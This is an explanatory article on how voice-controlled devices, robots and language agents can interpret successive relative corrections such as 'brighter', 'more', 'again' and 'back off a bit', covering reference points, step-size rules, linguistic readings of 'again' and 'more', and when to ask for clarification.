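# How an agent should interpret successive relative corrections such as "more", "again" and "back off a bit"

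## What a relative correction leaves unsaid

A *relative correction* is a command that asks for a change from some reference point without giving the final value. Examples include "brighter", "a bit slower", "again" and "back off a little", but not "set it to 67 percent". People give these commands to lamps, thermostats, robot arms and language models, often several in a row, and the agent (the program, device or robot receiving the command) must turn each one into a definite change. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) call this "relative feedback" in *CueLearner*, a method for training robots from feedback such as "more to the left", and note that others write "relative correction" or "directional feedback".

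Someone sits down to read beside a voice-controlled lamp and says "brighter". The lamp brightens, and they say "a bit more". It brightens again, this time too much, so they say "no, back off a bit". Another person in the room would easily follow this, though none of the three commands contains a number and the second doesn't mention light.

King, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a lamp and a thermostat that run small language models. Their paper, *Thoughtful Things*, sorts commands by how much the speaker specifies. "Set to 50% brightness" is well specified. "Make it dimmer" is moderately underspecified because it gives a setting and a direction but no value. "It's too bright" is fully underspecified because the speaker only complains and the agent must work out the remedy. Relative corrections include the second kind of command and any complaint that makes the direction plain. "This doesn't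 feel good", said to a robot wiping someone's arm, is not a relative correction because it gives no direction, so the agent has to ask.

### A lamp with a hidden target

Suppose the lamp's brightness runs from 0 to 100, the scale that Amazon's *Alexa.BrightnessController* uses for light bulbs, and that it is now at 40. The *hidden target*, the value that would satisfy the person, is 67, and the agent has to infer it. The person may not know the number either, but will recognise the right brightness on seeing it.

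The *tolerance* is how far a value can be from the hidden target, 67, and still satisfy the person. Here it is 2 points, so anything from 65 to 69 will do. The person says "brighter" below 65, "dimmer" above 69, and nothing in between. Real people are less consistent, but this simple case is enough to show what information the agent lacks.

### What the agent has to fill in

The agent must first work out which *controlled quantity* the person wants to change, such as brightness, speed, force, position or the length of a text. The lamp in the example has only one, but a robot arm has several, and people stop naming the one they mean once it seems obvious. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PEC-Home*, a dataset of simulated household commands, divide a complete command into room, device, operation and parameters (26 degrees, say). They modelled their commands on research into how conversation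 partners shorten their descriptions as they build up shared context. The speaker drops the room first, then the operation and its parameters, and eventually names only the device. Someone who says "brighter" omits the device too and gives only the direction.

The missing parts have to come from the earlier context. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the language model in their assistive robot an example of this. A person says "Apply less force around my knee" and then just "Less." The robot should reduce the force at the same knee again, taking both the quantity and the place from the earlier command.

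The *reference point* is the value or event from which a relative correction is measured. For "brighter" it is usually the current value, but that can be ambiguous when the bulb is off. Amazon requires a bulb that is off to turn on at the adjusted level when a user asks for an adjustment, which leaves open what level to adjust from. If the bulb was at 40 before someone switched it off, an increase of 10 gives 50 when measured from the last lit value and 10 when measured from zero.

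A relative correction also leaves out the *step*, the amount by which the agent changes the controlled quantity after one command. A *degree word* such as "slightly", "a bit" or "much" scales the step but doesn't supply a number. In Google's *Smart Home Brightness Trait Schema*, a relative command carries either an exact percentage or a signed whole-number weight, from 0 to 5 in either direction, which the documentation describes as an "ambiguous amount". "Dim my light a little" becomes −1, and the device maker must decide how many points of brightness that is worth. Amazon's adjustment command has no weight field and requires a number, so the voice assistant must choose the amount before the bulb receives anything.

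Schiavi and colleagues build the missing amount into their definition. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. The feedback h is the direction in which Q rises fastest as the action changes, scaled to length one:

h = (∂Q/∂a) / ‖∂Q/∂a‖, or h = 0 if the action is already the best one.

With a single quantity, a direction of length one can only be +1 or −1. If the person's satisfaction falls steadily as the lamp's brightness moves away from 67, the feedback is +1, or "brighter", both at 40, where the lamp is 27 points short, and at 64, where it is 3 points short.

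Leaving out the amount makes a correction easier to get right. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) contrasts corrections that carry a magnitude with corrections that carry only a direction. Methods that use the magnitude usually assume that the corrected behaviour is better than the original, which limits how large a correction the person may give. If the lamp is at 40 and the target is 67, "up by 30" takes it to 70 and helps. "Up by 60" takes it to 100, which is 33 points from the target instead of 27. Any increase above 54 makes things worse. Someone who says only "brighter" can't make that mistake, but the agent can, because it has to choose the amount.

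Last, the person does not say when to stop. In the definition above, a trainer can report zero, meaning that the action needs no improvement, but at home most people go quiet instead. Silence at 65 probably means the light is fine, though the person might have left the room or given up.

### Why a run of commands differs from a single one

Suppose the lamp is at 40 and the agent answers the first "brighter" with a step of 10. The lamp is now at 50, and the person says "brighter" again. If the step had been 35, the lamp would be at 75, and the same person, with the same target, would have said "dimmer". This would be a *reversal*, a command in the opposite direction to the one before it. The second command depends on the agent's first step as well as on what the person wants, so an agent that forgets its step can't interpret the command properly.

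*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed the same kind of dependence in praise and blame. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal and rated each of its moves on a slider. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it took the same passable route for everyone. Ratings of the first move on that route leaned positive among people who had seen the dog behave badly and negative among the rest. Praise doesn't indicate a direction of change, so the experiment bears on relative corrections only by analogy. The analogy seems close, though, because people respond to how the behaviour compares with what they have just seen.

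A run of commands also contains information that no single command does. An agent that knows the tolerance, and trusts the person to be consistent, learns from "brighter" at 40 that the target is above 42. With steps of 10, two more "brighter" commands at 50 and 60 raise that lower bound to 52 and then 62. At 70 the person says "dimmer", which puts the target below 68. Together the four commands narrow the target to a 6-point range, from 62 to 68. The most informative single command, "brighter" at 60, narrows it only to between 62 and 100. A *memoryless rule*, which updates using only the current value and the latest command, discards this extra information. If the lamp returns to 60 and the person says "brighter", the rule treats the command exactly as it did the first time, although the agent has since learned that 70 is too bright.

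When more than one quantity can change, a single command can mislead the agent. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which happens to bring the arms closer together. A robot that interprets this push in isolation concludes that the person wants the bag squeezed. It would avoid this mistake if it also considered the next correction, to the other arm.

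Li and colleagues describe what the person wants through *features*, measurable properties of behaviour that a person may care about, such as distance from an obstacle. *Reward weights* are numbers that represent how much each feature matters to the person. The reward for a motion ξ is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight: R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ lists the features and θ the weights. The agent has to infer the weights, just as it has to infer the number 67 in the lamp example.

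A sequence of relative corrections can cause *drift*, a gap between the result and what the person intended that grows over several turns. Drift is fairly unlikely when someone adjusts a lamp, because they see the whole result each time. But someone who asks a language model to make a long report "shorter", then "a bit shorter", may not notice which facts were lost.

### The turn-by-turn record

To use any of this the agent has to keep a record with five entries per turn. Here is the exchange from above, with arbitrary step sizes and one more step at the end:

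| Turn | Value before | Command | Step taken | Value after | Limit hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | "brighter" | +10 | 50 | no |
| 2 | 50 | "brighter" | +10 | 60 | no |
| 3 | 60 | "brighter" | +10 | 70 | no |
| 4 | 70 | "dimmer" | −5 | 65 | no |

At 65 the person says nothing more.

The table has separate columns for the values before and after each turn because someone may adjust the knob by hand between turns. The agent can detect this when the value before one turn differs from the value after the previous one. Where possible, the value after should come from the device rather than from the agent's own arithmetic. Amazon requires a device that carries out an adjustment to report every property that changed. Some bulbs can't report anything, and Google reserves its relative brightness command for those. The agent then knows only which steps it asked for, so the values it records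 are estimates.

The last column concerns the *limit*, the highest or lowest value that hardware, safety or feasibility allows the agent to set. The lamp's 100 is a hardware limit. Wang and colleagues cap their robot's speed at 0.1 metres per second for safety. *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (2021) gives an example of an infeasible correction, one that would move a robot beyond its reach. *Clamping* means replacing a requested value beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the lamp is at 95, a step of 10 would take it to 105, so the agent clamps to 100 and the actual step is 5. If the person says "brighter" again, the step is 0.

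Clamping at the bottom of the range needs some care. Under Google's *Brightness relative command*, a bulb set to 0 powers off. If the bulb is at 5 and the agent responds to "dimmer" with a step of −10, clamping the result to 0 turns off a light the user only asked to dim.

Ordinary logs may not show that a device has reached its limit. Home Assistant's *Events* documents the log of a widely used home-automation program. The program writes one entry when it performs an action, with the parameters, and another when a device's state changes, with the old and new states. A "brighter" command produces only the first entry if the lamp is already at 100, but also if the bulb never received the command. Without a separate field for the limit, a later reader of the log can't tell whether the person wanted more light than the lamp can give or had a faulty bulb.

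Existing systems often keep less information than the table contains. Wang and colleagues pass their language model only the most recent exchange. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, keep a stack of spoken corrections to a robot arm, such as "tilt down a little bit". The user presses a button to remove the latest correction once the robot has dealt with it, but the model takes only the newest utterance as input. Either design can be enough to carry out the next command, but neither keeps enough information to narrow the target to 6 points.

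### A change now, or a preference for later

A person who says "brighter" may be asking for a *present change*, which alters the lamp's output now, or expressing a *lasting preference*, which alters what the agent does on later occasions. The word is the same in both cases, so someone who asks for more light to read by has not necessarily asked for a brighter lamp tomorrow.

Thermostat designers have had to deal with this for years. With learning switched off, a manually set temperature holds only until the next scheduled change, according to Nest's *An introduction to learning*. With learning on, Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* explains that similar adjustments a couple of days in a row become part of the schedule. The thermostat checks for a pattern to determine whether to apply them every day, on weekdays or on one day of the week. According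 to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat can either update the schedule and notify the user or suggest the update and wait for approval.

Language agents that write notes to themselves face the same problem with less structure. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives a small formal example in which an action is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in any other. The agent can store the action with or without its context. If it stores the action alone and later follows the note literally, its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a later situation x is not the original one. For example, if the lamp is used for reading one time in five, a note to keep it at the brightness chosen for reading, without mentioning reading, is wrong four times in five.

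Writing the context down does not fully solve this, because an agent may still apply the note too widely. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case where a user accepts a suggestion "for calls with Leah only" and agents later apply it beyond those calls.

*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, creates no new memories from corrections that concern only the current task. It stores corrections tied to a kind of situation with the conditions under which they apply, and stores only durable preferences without conditions. Relative corrections should probably be treated as concerning only the current task by default, because they lose their meaning once the reference point is gone. The four turns in the table moved the lamp up by 25 points, from 40 to 65. If the agent stores "this person likes it 25 brighter" and the lamp starts the next evening at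 65, it goes to 90, 23 points above the target. If the agent does store something, it should store the value the person settled on and the occasion, in this case about 65 for reading in the evening.

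## What "more", "again" and "less" refer back to

The shortest relative corrections, such as "more", "again" and "less", often name neither the quantity nor the reference point. The agent can recover both from its turn-by-turn record in five steps:

1. Find the controlled quantity. If the command doesn't name it, take it from the latest command that did, unless the person is looking or pointing at something else.
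2. Find the earlier event. This may be a step the agent took, a change the person made by hand, or a whole attempt at a task.
3. List the possible reference points, such as the current value, the value before the event and the size of the event.
4. Work out the value to which each possible reading would lead.
5. Compare those values. If they are no further apart than the tolerance, any of them will do. If they are further apart, weigh how likely each reading is against the cost of getting it wrong, and ask if a mistake would be expensive.

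Finding the event and the reference point is harder than it looks, because "more" and "again" each have several readings.

### Two readings of "more"

Suppose a robot arm is 20 cm above a table. A person says "raise the arm 6 cm", the arm goes to 26 cm, and the person says "more". On the *comparative* reading, they want the next lift to be larger than 6 cm. On the *additive* reading, they want the arm raised some further amount, and 1 cm could be enough.

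Greenberg's *Additivity in the Domain of Eventualities* illustrates the additive reading with Oliver Twist. When Oliver asks for "some more", he wants gruel in addition to what he has eaten, and doesn't care whether the second helping is bigger than the first. Thomas's *Incremental 'more'* (2010) describes a day when it rained for three hours in the morning and "a little more" in the afternoon, where the afternoon rain may have lasted less than three hours.

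Suppose an arm has just risen 6 cm to a height of 26 cm, and the person says "more". The hidden target is 27 cm, with a tolerance of 1 cm. An agent that uses the additive reading, in which "more" means a further amount, and lifts 1 cm reaches the target. An agent that uses the comparative reading, in which "more" means a larger lift than the last one, goes above 32 cm. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because a person who wanted a big second lift and got 1 cm can say "more" again. Choosing a lift that fits both readings doesn't solve the problem. A lift of 7 cm fits both, but it puts the arm at 33 cm, 6 cm too high.

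Greenberg's conditions on the additive reading help the agent tell it from the comparative one. There has to be an earlier or simultaneous event involving the same kind of thing. After "I bought 3 apples", "I bought more carrots" can only be comparative. The two events also have to fall under one description. Someone who finds four coins can then receive two more, since both are ways of getting coins, but can't then "lose two more". Finally, the events have to add up to something larger. If two strangers bake cakes for separate birthday parties, the second hasn't baked "more" in the additive sense unless the cakes count toward a shared total, as when a rich man gives money to poor children for every birthday cake baked in the world.

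The agent can check this last condition by looking at whether the result of the earlier event is still there. If the arm is still at 26 cm, another lift adds to the first and "more" is probably additive. If the arm goes back to 20 cm between lifts, as it might when demonstrating an exercise, two lifts never add up to a greater height, so "more" probably means a higher lift than last time, above 26 cm. When the person gives an amount, both cases lead to the same height. If the arm has stayed up, "2 cm more" means 26 + 2 = 28 cm, and if it has gone back down, it means a lift of 6 + 2 = 8 cm from 20 cm, which is also 28 cm. The agent should not mix the two and lift 8 cm from 26 cm.

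The additive reading also works only with measures that add up. In Greenberg's terms, a measure f is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for two separate amounts x and y. Two litres of water and one litre more make three litres. But if water at 30 degrees spills on the carpet, nobody describes a second spill as "10 degrees more", because the temperatures of the two spills don't add. A thermostat's setting is therefore not additive, but changes to it are, so two rises of 2 degrees make a rise of 4. An agent that hears "more" after "set it to 20 degrees" should raise the setting by a step, not by another 20 degrees.

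*Underspecification in Degree Operators* (Thomas, 2018) traces both readings, and a third that expresses continuation, to one core meaning: a rising segment of a scale. The readings differ in which scale they use and where the segment starts and ends. In the arm example, the additive reading starts at 26 cm on the scale of heights, and the comparative reading starts at 6 cm on the scale of lift sizes. An agent that stores only the number, and not whether it is a height or a lift size, can't tell the two readings apart.

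Many languages have a separate word for the additive reading, and Greenberg lists French, Italian, Chinese, German and Modern Hebrew among them. An agent that first translates every command into English may lose the word that would have shown which reading the user meant.

After a reversal, "more" is ambiguous. Suppose the person has the arm raised to 26 cm, says "down a bit", sees it go to 24 cm, and says "more". The lift and the descent are in opposite directions, so "more" can continue only one of them. It most likely continues the descent, but the person may have decided they want more height after all.

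"Less" is ambiguous in a similar way. If a lamp has just gone from 60 to 50 in response to "dimmer", "less" could mean less light, which takes it below 50, or less dimming, which takes it back towards 60. The earlier example, "Apply less force around my knee" followed by "Less", is easier to interpret because the first command named the force and "less" repeats its direction. An agent should therefore record the words of the earlier command as well as the change it made.

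### Three readings of "again"

In *Revisiting again*, Patel-Grosz and Beck distinguish three readings of the sentence "Leo jumped up again". Leo may have jumped up before (the *repetitive* reading), he may merely have been up before (*restitutive*), or he may have sat down before (*counterdirectional*). An agent can treat these as instructions to repeat an event, restore a state or reverse an event.

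The restoring reading of "again" doesn't require the event to have happened before. *Arguments for a Lexical Ambiguity Approach to Restitutive Readings with Again* (2025) uses the example of a newly built rocket that leaves the Earth's atmosphere one day and enters it "again" the next. The rocket had been inside the atmosphere before but had never entered it.

Suppose the arm has risen from 20 to 26 cm, and the person then pulls it down 3 cm by hand and says "raise it again". A second case is the same, except that the arm sinks another centimetre under a load before they speak.

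| Reading | What it refers back to | Result from 23 cm | Result from 22 cm, after sinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | the 6 cm lift | 29 cm | 28 cm |
| Restore | the height of 26 cm | 26 cm | 26 cm |
| Reverse | the 3 cm pull | 26 cm | 25 cm |

From 23 cm, restoring and reversing lead to the same place, so the agent only has to decide whether to repeat. From 22 cm, all three lead to different places, but with a tolerance of 1 cm the choice between restoring and reversing still doesn't matter. A later section covers how an agent should carry out "undo" and other requests to go back.

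The 6 cm in the top row is an assumption. "Raise it again" implies that someone raised the arm before, but not necessarily by the same distance. "Raise it 6 cm again" implies an earlier lift of 6 cm. Word order matters. *Arguments for a Lexical Ambiguity Approach* gives the example that "I prepared dinner at six o'clock again" implies an earlier dinner at six, while "I prepared dinner again at six o'clock" only implies an earlier dinner. Similarly, "raise it slowly again" refers to an earlier slow lift, while "raise it again, slowly" may come from someone who thought the first lift was too fast.

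Several other cues can narrow the choice:

- **Stress.** Saying "open the door AGAIN", with emphasis on the last word, leaves only the repeating reading. An agent that works from a plain transcript loses this cue.
- **Position.** Putting "again" before the verb has the same effect. At the start of a sentence it can also mean "I repeat", so "Again, raise the arm" may come from someone who thinks the robot didn't hear. If the first command is still waiting, the agent should do one lift, not two.
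- **Near-synonyms.** "For the second time" only repeats, in sentences where "again" could also restore. "Once more" allows either.
- **Who acted.** If Brendan kicks a ball towards the net and it falls short, Anne can kick it "again". The earlier event can therefore be someone else's. If a person lifts the arm 4 cm by hand and says "again", the robot should probably copy that lift, which it can only do if its record includes changes made by hand.

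### One meaning or several

Linguists disagree about where these readings come from. Von Stechow (1996) gives "again" one meaning, roughly "this has happened before", an account Beck has also defended. The readings then depend on how much of the sentence "this" covers. The meaning of "open the door" includes a result, the door being open. If "again" applies to the whole event, the sentence describes a repetition. If it applies only to the result, the sentence describes a restoration. Fabricius-Hansen (2001) instead gives "again" two meanings, one for repeating an event and one for reversing it. Jäger and Blutner (2003) also give it two meanings, one for repeating an event and one for restoring its result.

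Word order is the main evidence that "again" has a single meaning. Patel-Grosz and Beck explain that German *wieder* ("again") allows both readings after the object but only the repeating one before it. We would expect this if the word's position determines how much of the sentence it covers.

*Arguments for a Lexical Ambiguity Approach* defends a version of Jäger and Blutner's theory and attributes similar effects in English to emphasis, since "again" carries audible stress when it comes early in a sentence. Korean has one word for repetition only (*tto*), one for restoration only (*tolo*), and one for both (*tasi*). The paper also considers "I kicked her the ball again", said when she started the game with the ball and nobody had kicked it to her since. Here "again" marks a return to her having the ball, but the paper argues that no separate part of the sentence's structure stands for that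 state, so under the single-meaning theory "again" has nothing to attach to.

Speakers also differ in whether they accept "again" to mean restoring an earlier state. In the paper's survey of eight English speakers, seven accepted this use for polishing a tarnished medal, six for repainting faded flowers and five for shaving off a first beard. Of ten Japanese speakers, eight rejected the restoring reading of *mata* ("again") with the verb for "forget". These surveys are small and informal, but they make it risky to assume that every user can use "again" in this sense.

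The dispute rarely matters to an agent, because restoring and reversing usually describe the same situations, as in the 23 cm column of the table. Patel-Grosz and Beck themselves point out that if Leo was up and is now jumping up, he must have come down in between. The agent needs to distinguish restoring from reversing when something else has changed the quantity in the meantime.

They also differ when an action has no end state to restore. In earlier English, "she wrote again to him" could mean that she wrote back. Patel-Grosz and Beck report that present-day English has lost this use, so "wave again" can only mean to wave another time. But in Kutchi Gujarati, an Indo-Aryan language, the corresponding word can still describe phoning someone back. It can also describe restoring a state or repeating an action, and Patel-Grosz and Beck conclude in *Different again* that both theories are needed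 to explain the language. A developer who supports several languages should therefore test the readings in each one rather than carry over a rule from English.

People find the repeating reading of "again" easier to recognise than the restoring one, in which a change is reversed to bring back an earlier state. In *Informed crowdsourcing for annotating semantic variation and change*, Kopf and Gergel (2022) briefly trained 128 students to label 328 uses of "again" in English texts from the 17th to the 19th century, with the surrounding text available. The students' majority vote agreed with experts on 92 percent of the repeating uses but only 74 percent of the restoring ones. Part of the gap is probably because most of the students were native German speakers reading old prose, since agreement on the restoring uses rose from 67 percent for the 17th century to 83 percent for the 19th. The experts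 classed 176 uses as repeating and 121 as restoring, so neither is rare. An agent could score well on "again" overall but poorly on the restoring uses, so a developer should measure the two separately.

### How much people leave out

*Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how people talk to a robotic wall. Each of the wall's three columns could bulge outwards to form a shelf and move it up or down. Twelve participants had to get the wall to form shelves at particular heights and put coloured blocks on them. They believed the wall was responding to them, but an experimenter was operating it.

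In the voice-only stage, participants left out the column in 38 percent of their commands for a new shelf and 70 percent of their commands to adjust an existing one. They did this even though the experimenters had told them that the wall's vision and touch were off for this stage, so they had no reason to think the wall could detect where they were looking.

When a request for a new shelf was incomplete, the operator relied mostly on gaze and posture. For adjustments, the operator relied mainly on the order of events, because a vague adjustment usually followed a clearer request for a new shelf. This supports taking the quantity from the latest command that named it. The study doesn't report how often that rule alone would have picked the right column, and the rule would fail if someone adjusted the left shelf, walked to the right one and said "lower".

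Some commands used a reference point other than the current height. One participant said "right column, match left", which sets one column's height by another's, and others asked for "the second notch from the bottom" or told the wall to "return to the previous position". A record that holds only the latest value of the latest column can't support any of these. Participants also wondered whether "left" meant their left or the wall's, which a designer must decide in advance.

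PEC-Home, the set of simulated household commands from the previous section, tests what happens as commands get shorter. Shan and colleagues built 1,780 dialogues around 1,424 fictional users, each with four versions of a request. A typical example of the shortest version is "Could you take care of it for me tonight?", where "it" is an air conditioner. In one part of the test, three people with different preferences share a home, and in the other, a user's preference depends on conditions in the home. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, carried out the right operation when it could retrieve earlier dialogue.

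| What the command leaves out | Three people sharing | Preference varies with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 92% |
| Room | 93% | 88% |
| Room, operation and value | 76% | 61% |
| Everything but the device | 56% | 51% |

Without the earlier dialogue, none of the ten models that Shan and colleagues tested got more than 2.3 percent of the shortest commands right. Training two smaller models further, still without the dialogue, helped with fuller commands but not with the shortest. Training can't supply the missing value, which is in the history. More history isn't always better, though. When the researchers filled the memory with irrelevant material, accuracy fell as the commands got shorter.

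The percentages are weak evidence about current models, because all the models tested are old by now and the researchers left out reasoning models for responding slowly. GPT-4o also wrote the commands, although human checkers judged 94.5 percent of a sample to meet the intended standard. Newer models will probably still need a history. But PEC-Home tests whether an agent can recall a stored preference, and its shortest commands name a device without a direction, while "a bit cooler" gives only a direction. A good score therefore wouldn't show that an agent can find the right reference point for a relative correction.

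*LMPVC*, a voice-control system for industrial robots, comes closer to that. It uses a language model running on a local computer to turn each command into a short program (Parikka and Pieters, 2025, *LMPVC and Policy Bank*). For "Move a little down", the program reads the arm's current position, subtracts 5 cm from its height and moves the arm to the new position. The system can keep this program as context for interpreting "Just a bit more" as the next command. Parikka and Pieters report that this works but give no success rate and don't say how far the arm moved the second time. How far it should move depends on the degree words, which the next section covers.

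In another example, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 5 cm, and the user says "Double the radius". The new program draws a circle with a radius of 10 cm. The reference point is a number in the earlier program, not the position of the arm.

A stored program works well for repeating an action because it contains the direction and the amount. Running the "a little down" program again lowers the arm another 5 cm from its current height. The program isn't enough to restore an earlier state, because it looks up the starting height when it runs but doesn't save it. If someone moves the arm by hand and then says "put it back up again", the agent also needs a record of the arm's height before and after each turn.

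### When to act and when to ask

If the readings lead to different actions, the agent can act on one of them or ask. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, model this choice with *expected regret*, the amount an agent can expect to lose by acting now instead of after learning exactly what the person wants. Let g be a possible goal, P(g) its probability and U(g, r) the value of response r if g is the real goal. The expected regret of the best available response r* is

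ExpRegret(r*) = Σ P(g) · [max U(g, r) − U(g, r*)],

where the sum runs over the goals and the maximum over the responses. A simple rule for an agent is to ask when this number is larger than the cost of asking.

Suppose the arm went up to 26 cm, came down to 24 cm and then got the command "more". There is an 80 percent chance that the person wants it another 2 cm lower, at 22 cm, and a 20 percent chance that they want it back at 26 cm. Either mistake leaves the arm 4 cm from where it should be. If each centimetre of error counts as one point of loss, lowering the arm has an expected regret of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and raising it has an expected regret of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If being asked a question is as bad for the person as 1 cm of error, the agent should lower the arm without asking, because 0.8 is less than 1.

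Now suppose the arm is holding a soldering iron just above a circuit board, and lowering it by mistake carries a penalty of 30 points. The expected regret of lowering becomes 0.2 × 30 = 6, while that of raising is still 3.2. Raising the arm now has the lower expected regret, even though the person probably wanted it lowered. Since 3.2 is more than the penalty for asking a question, the agent should ask. A rule based only on confidence would treat both cases the same way, because the agent is 80 percent sure in each.

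People seem to weigh the same things. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 120 participants imagine scenes such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or to act. Some uncertainty, as with two cabinets instead of one, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. The rating for acting straight away fell by 26 points with some uncertainty and by another 8 with more. When a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking was about 4 points higher and the rating for acting was about 7 points lower.

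In a second experiment, 125 people chose how to answer questions such as "What drinks do you have?" Not knowing what the customer liked made them more likely to ask, but only when the list was long. When it was short, they named everything. The equivalent for a robot is an action that is acceptable on every reading, and if one is easy to carry out, the robot has no reason to ask.

The rule has worked for language models in other settings. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. None of these tasks involved relative corrections, and the difficult part for a robot or a lamp will be putting sensible numbers on the benefit and the effort. Expected regret is also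 only an upper bound on a question's benefit, because it assumes that the answer removes all doubt, and a reply such as "I don't know, just a bit more" removes little.

For most lamps and many arm movements, acting is the better default because the next command can correct a mistake. The operator of the robotic wall made errors on purpose, such as putting a shelf at the wrong height, and participants said afterwards that these hadn't frustrated them. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest this was because the errors were minor and easy to fix. The agent should still look at how the person corrects it. "No, the left one" means it picked the wrong quantity, and "no, I meant up" means it picked the wrong earlier event. In either case, it should try another reading from its list, because changing the step size won't help.

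## How large one step should be

Once the agent knows which quantity to change and where to measure from, it still has to choose an amount. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example "Move closer to the table". In a room with several tables, the command is ambiguous. It is also vague, because "closer" doesn't specify a distance. Asking which table the person means usually resolves the ambiguity, but asking how close helps less, since the person may have no distance in mind. So the agent generally has to pick a step and let the person react.

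### Three rules for a plain "brighter"

Suppose the agent hears a single "brighter" or "dimmer", with no degree word and no earlier commands. Let x be the lamp's current value on its scale from 0 to 100, and x′ the new value. The agent could use any of these rules:

- **Fixed step:** x′ = x + a for "brighter" and x − a for "dimmer".
- **Proportional step:** x′ = x(1 + p) for "brighter" and x / (1 + p) for "dimmer".
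- **Remaining-room step:** x′ = x + r(100 − x) for "brighter" and x − rx for "dimmer", so the lamp covers a share r of the distance to whichever end it is moving towards.

Here are the results with a = 10, p = 25 percent and r = 25 percent:

| Rule | "Brighter" at 40 | "Brighter" at 80 | "Dimmer" at 40 | "Dimmer" at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 50 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| Proportional step | 50 | 100 | 32 | 64 |
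| Remaining-room step | 55 | 85 | 30 | 60 |

With these settings, the fixed and proportional rules produce the same change for "brighter" at 40, so a developer who tests only at that level can't tell them apart. At 80, the same command moves the lamp by 10, 20 or 5 points, depending on the rule.

Each rule fails in some cases. A fixed step of 10 triples the light when the lamp is at 5 and overshoots the limit when the lamp is at 95, so it needs clamping. A proportional step can't raise the lamp from zero, because 25 percent of zero is zero. If the lamp accepts only whole numbers, it also gets stuck at 1, because 1.25 rounds down to 1. A remaining-room step never quite reaches the end of the scale. If the lamp is at 80, the person has to say "brighter" 11 times to get it above 99. This step also doesn't reverse exactly, since "brighter" takes the lamp from 40 to 55 and "dimmer" then takes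 it to 41.25.

Whichever rule the agent uses, the step has to be large enough for the person to notice, but it shouldn't be much wider than the range of values that would satisfy them. In the earlier lamp example, that range is 4 points wide, from 65 to 69. A 10-point step from 60 skips over it, which a 4-point step can't do. But with 4-point steps, the person has to say "brighter" seven times to get there from 40, which is a reason to change the step size during a session, as the next section describes.

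### What people can notice

The 19th-century physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest change a person can notice grows with the starting level. This relation is *Weber's law*, Δx = kx, where x is the starting level, Δx the smallest noticeable change, and k a constant that differs between the senses.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that k is 10 percent for the lamp. The smallest change the person can notice is then 4 points at 40 and 8 points at 80. A fixed step of 5 points is noticeable at 40 but not at 80, where the person will probably repeat the command because nothing seems to have happened. The remaining-room rule has the same problem, since its step at 80 is also 5 points. The proportional step is 10 points at 40 and 20 points at 80, which is two and a half times the smallest noticeable change in both cases.

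Something similar seems to hold for numbers. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, note that the gap between $3 and $6 feels larger than the gap between $1,543 and $1,546, so they analysed the logarithms of prices. A proportional step from x to x(1 + p) is a fixed step on a logarithmic scale, because it always adds log(1 + p) to log x.

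For loudness, the right rule depends on the units. Weber's law concerns the physical strength of the sound, but decibels are already logarithmic, so adding 10 decibels multiplies the sound's power by ten at any starting level. The agent should add a fixed number of decibels if the volume control works in decibels, and use a proportional step if it sets the power directly. Using 25 percent of a decibel value as the step would apply the proportional scaling twice.

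Brightness needs the same check. A proportional step is better if the lamp's percentage is a share of its full light output, but a fixed step is better if the manufacturer has already adjusted the scale so that equal steps look equal. Weber's law breaks down in very dim light and very quiet sound, where people need a proportionally larger change to notice anything. Using step = max(m, px), where m is the minimum step, corrects for this. With m = 2, a lamp at 4 goes to 6 instead of 5, and a lamp at 0 can turn on.

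A proportional step makes no sense for position, because the zero point is arbitrary. If a robot arm is 20 cm above a table that is 75 cm high, raising it by 25 percent means 5 cm when measured from the table and almost 24 cm when measured from the floor. Thermostats have the same problem, since 10 percent of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but 10 percent of the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 68 °F, is nearly 4 degrees Celsius. A fixed step works better for small adjustments to position or temperature. For a robot crossing a room, a share of the free distance ahead may be better.

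Text length has a true zero and usually no maximum, which favours a proportional step. "Shorter" might then cut a 2,000-word report to 1,500 words and a 100-word message to 75, whereas a fixed cut of 500 words would delete the whole message. The remaining-room rule is useful when there is little left to cut. If a 400-word summary needs 300 words for its essential facts, a 25 percent cut removes all 100 spare words at once, while cutting 25 percent of the spare text removes only 25.

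### Degree words as multipliers

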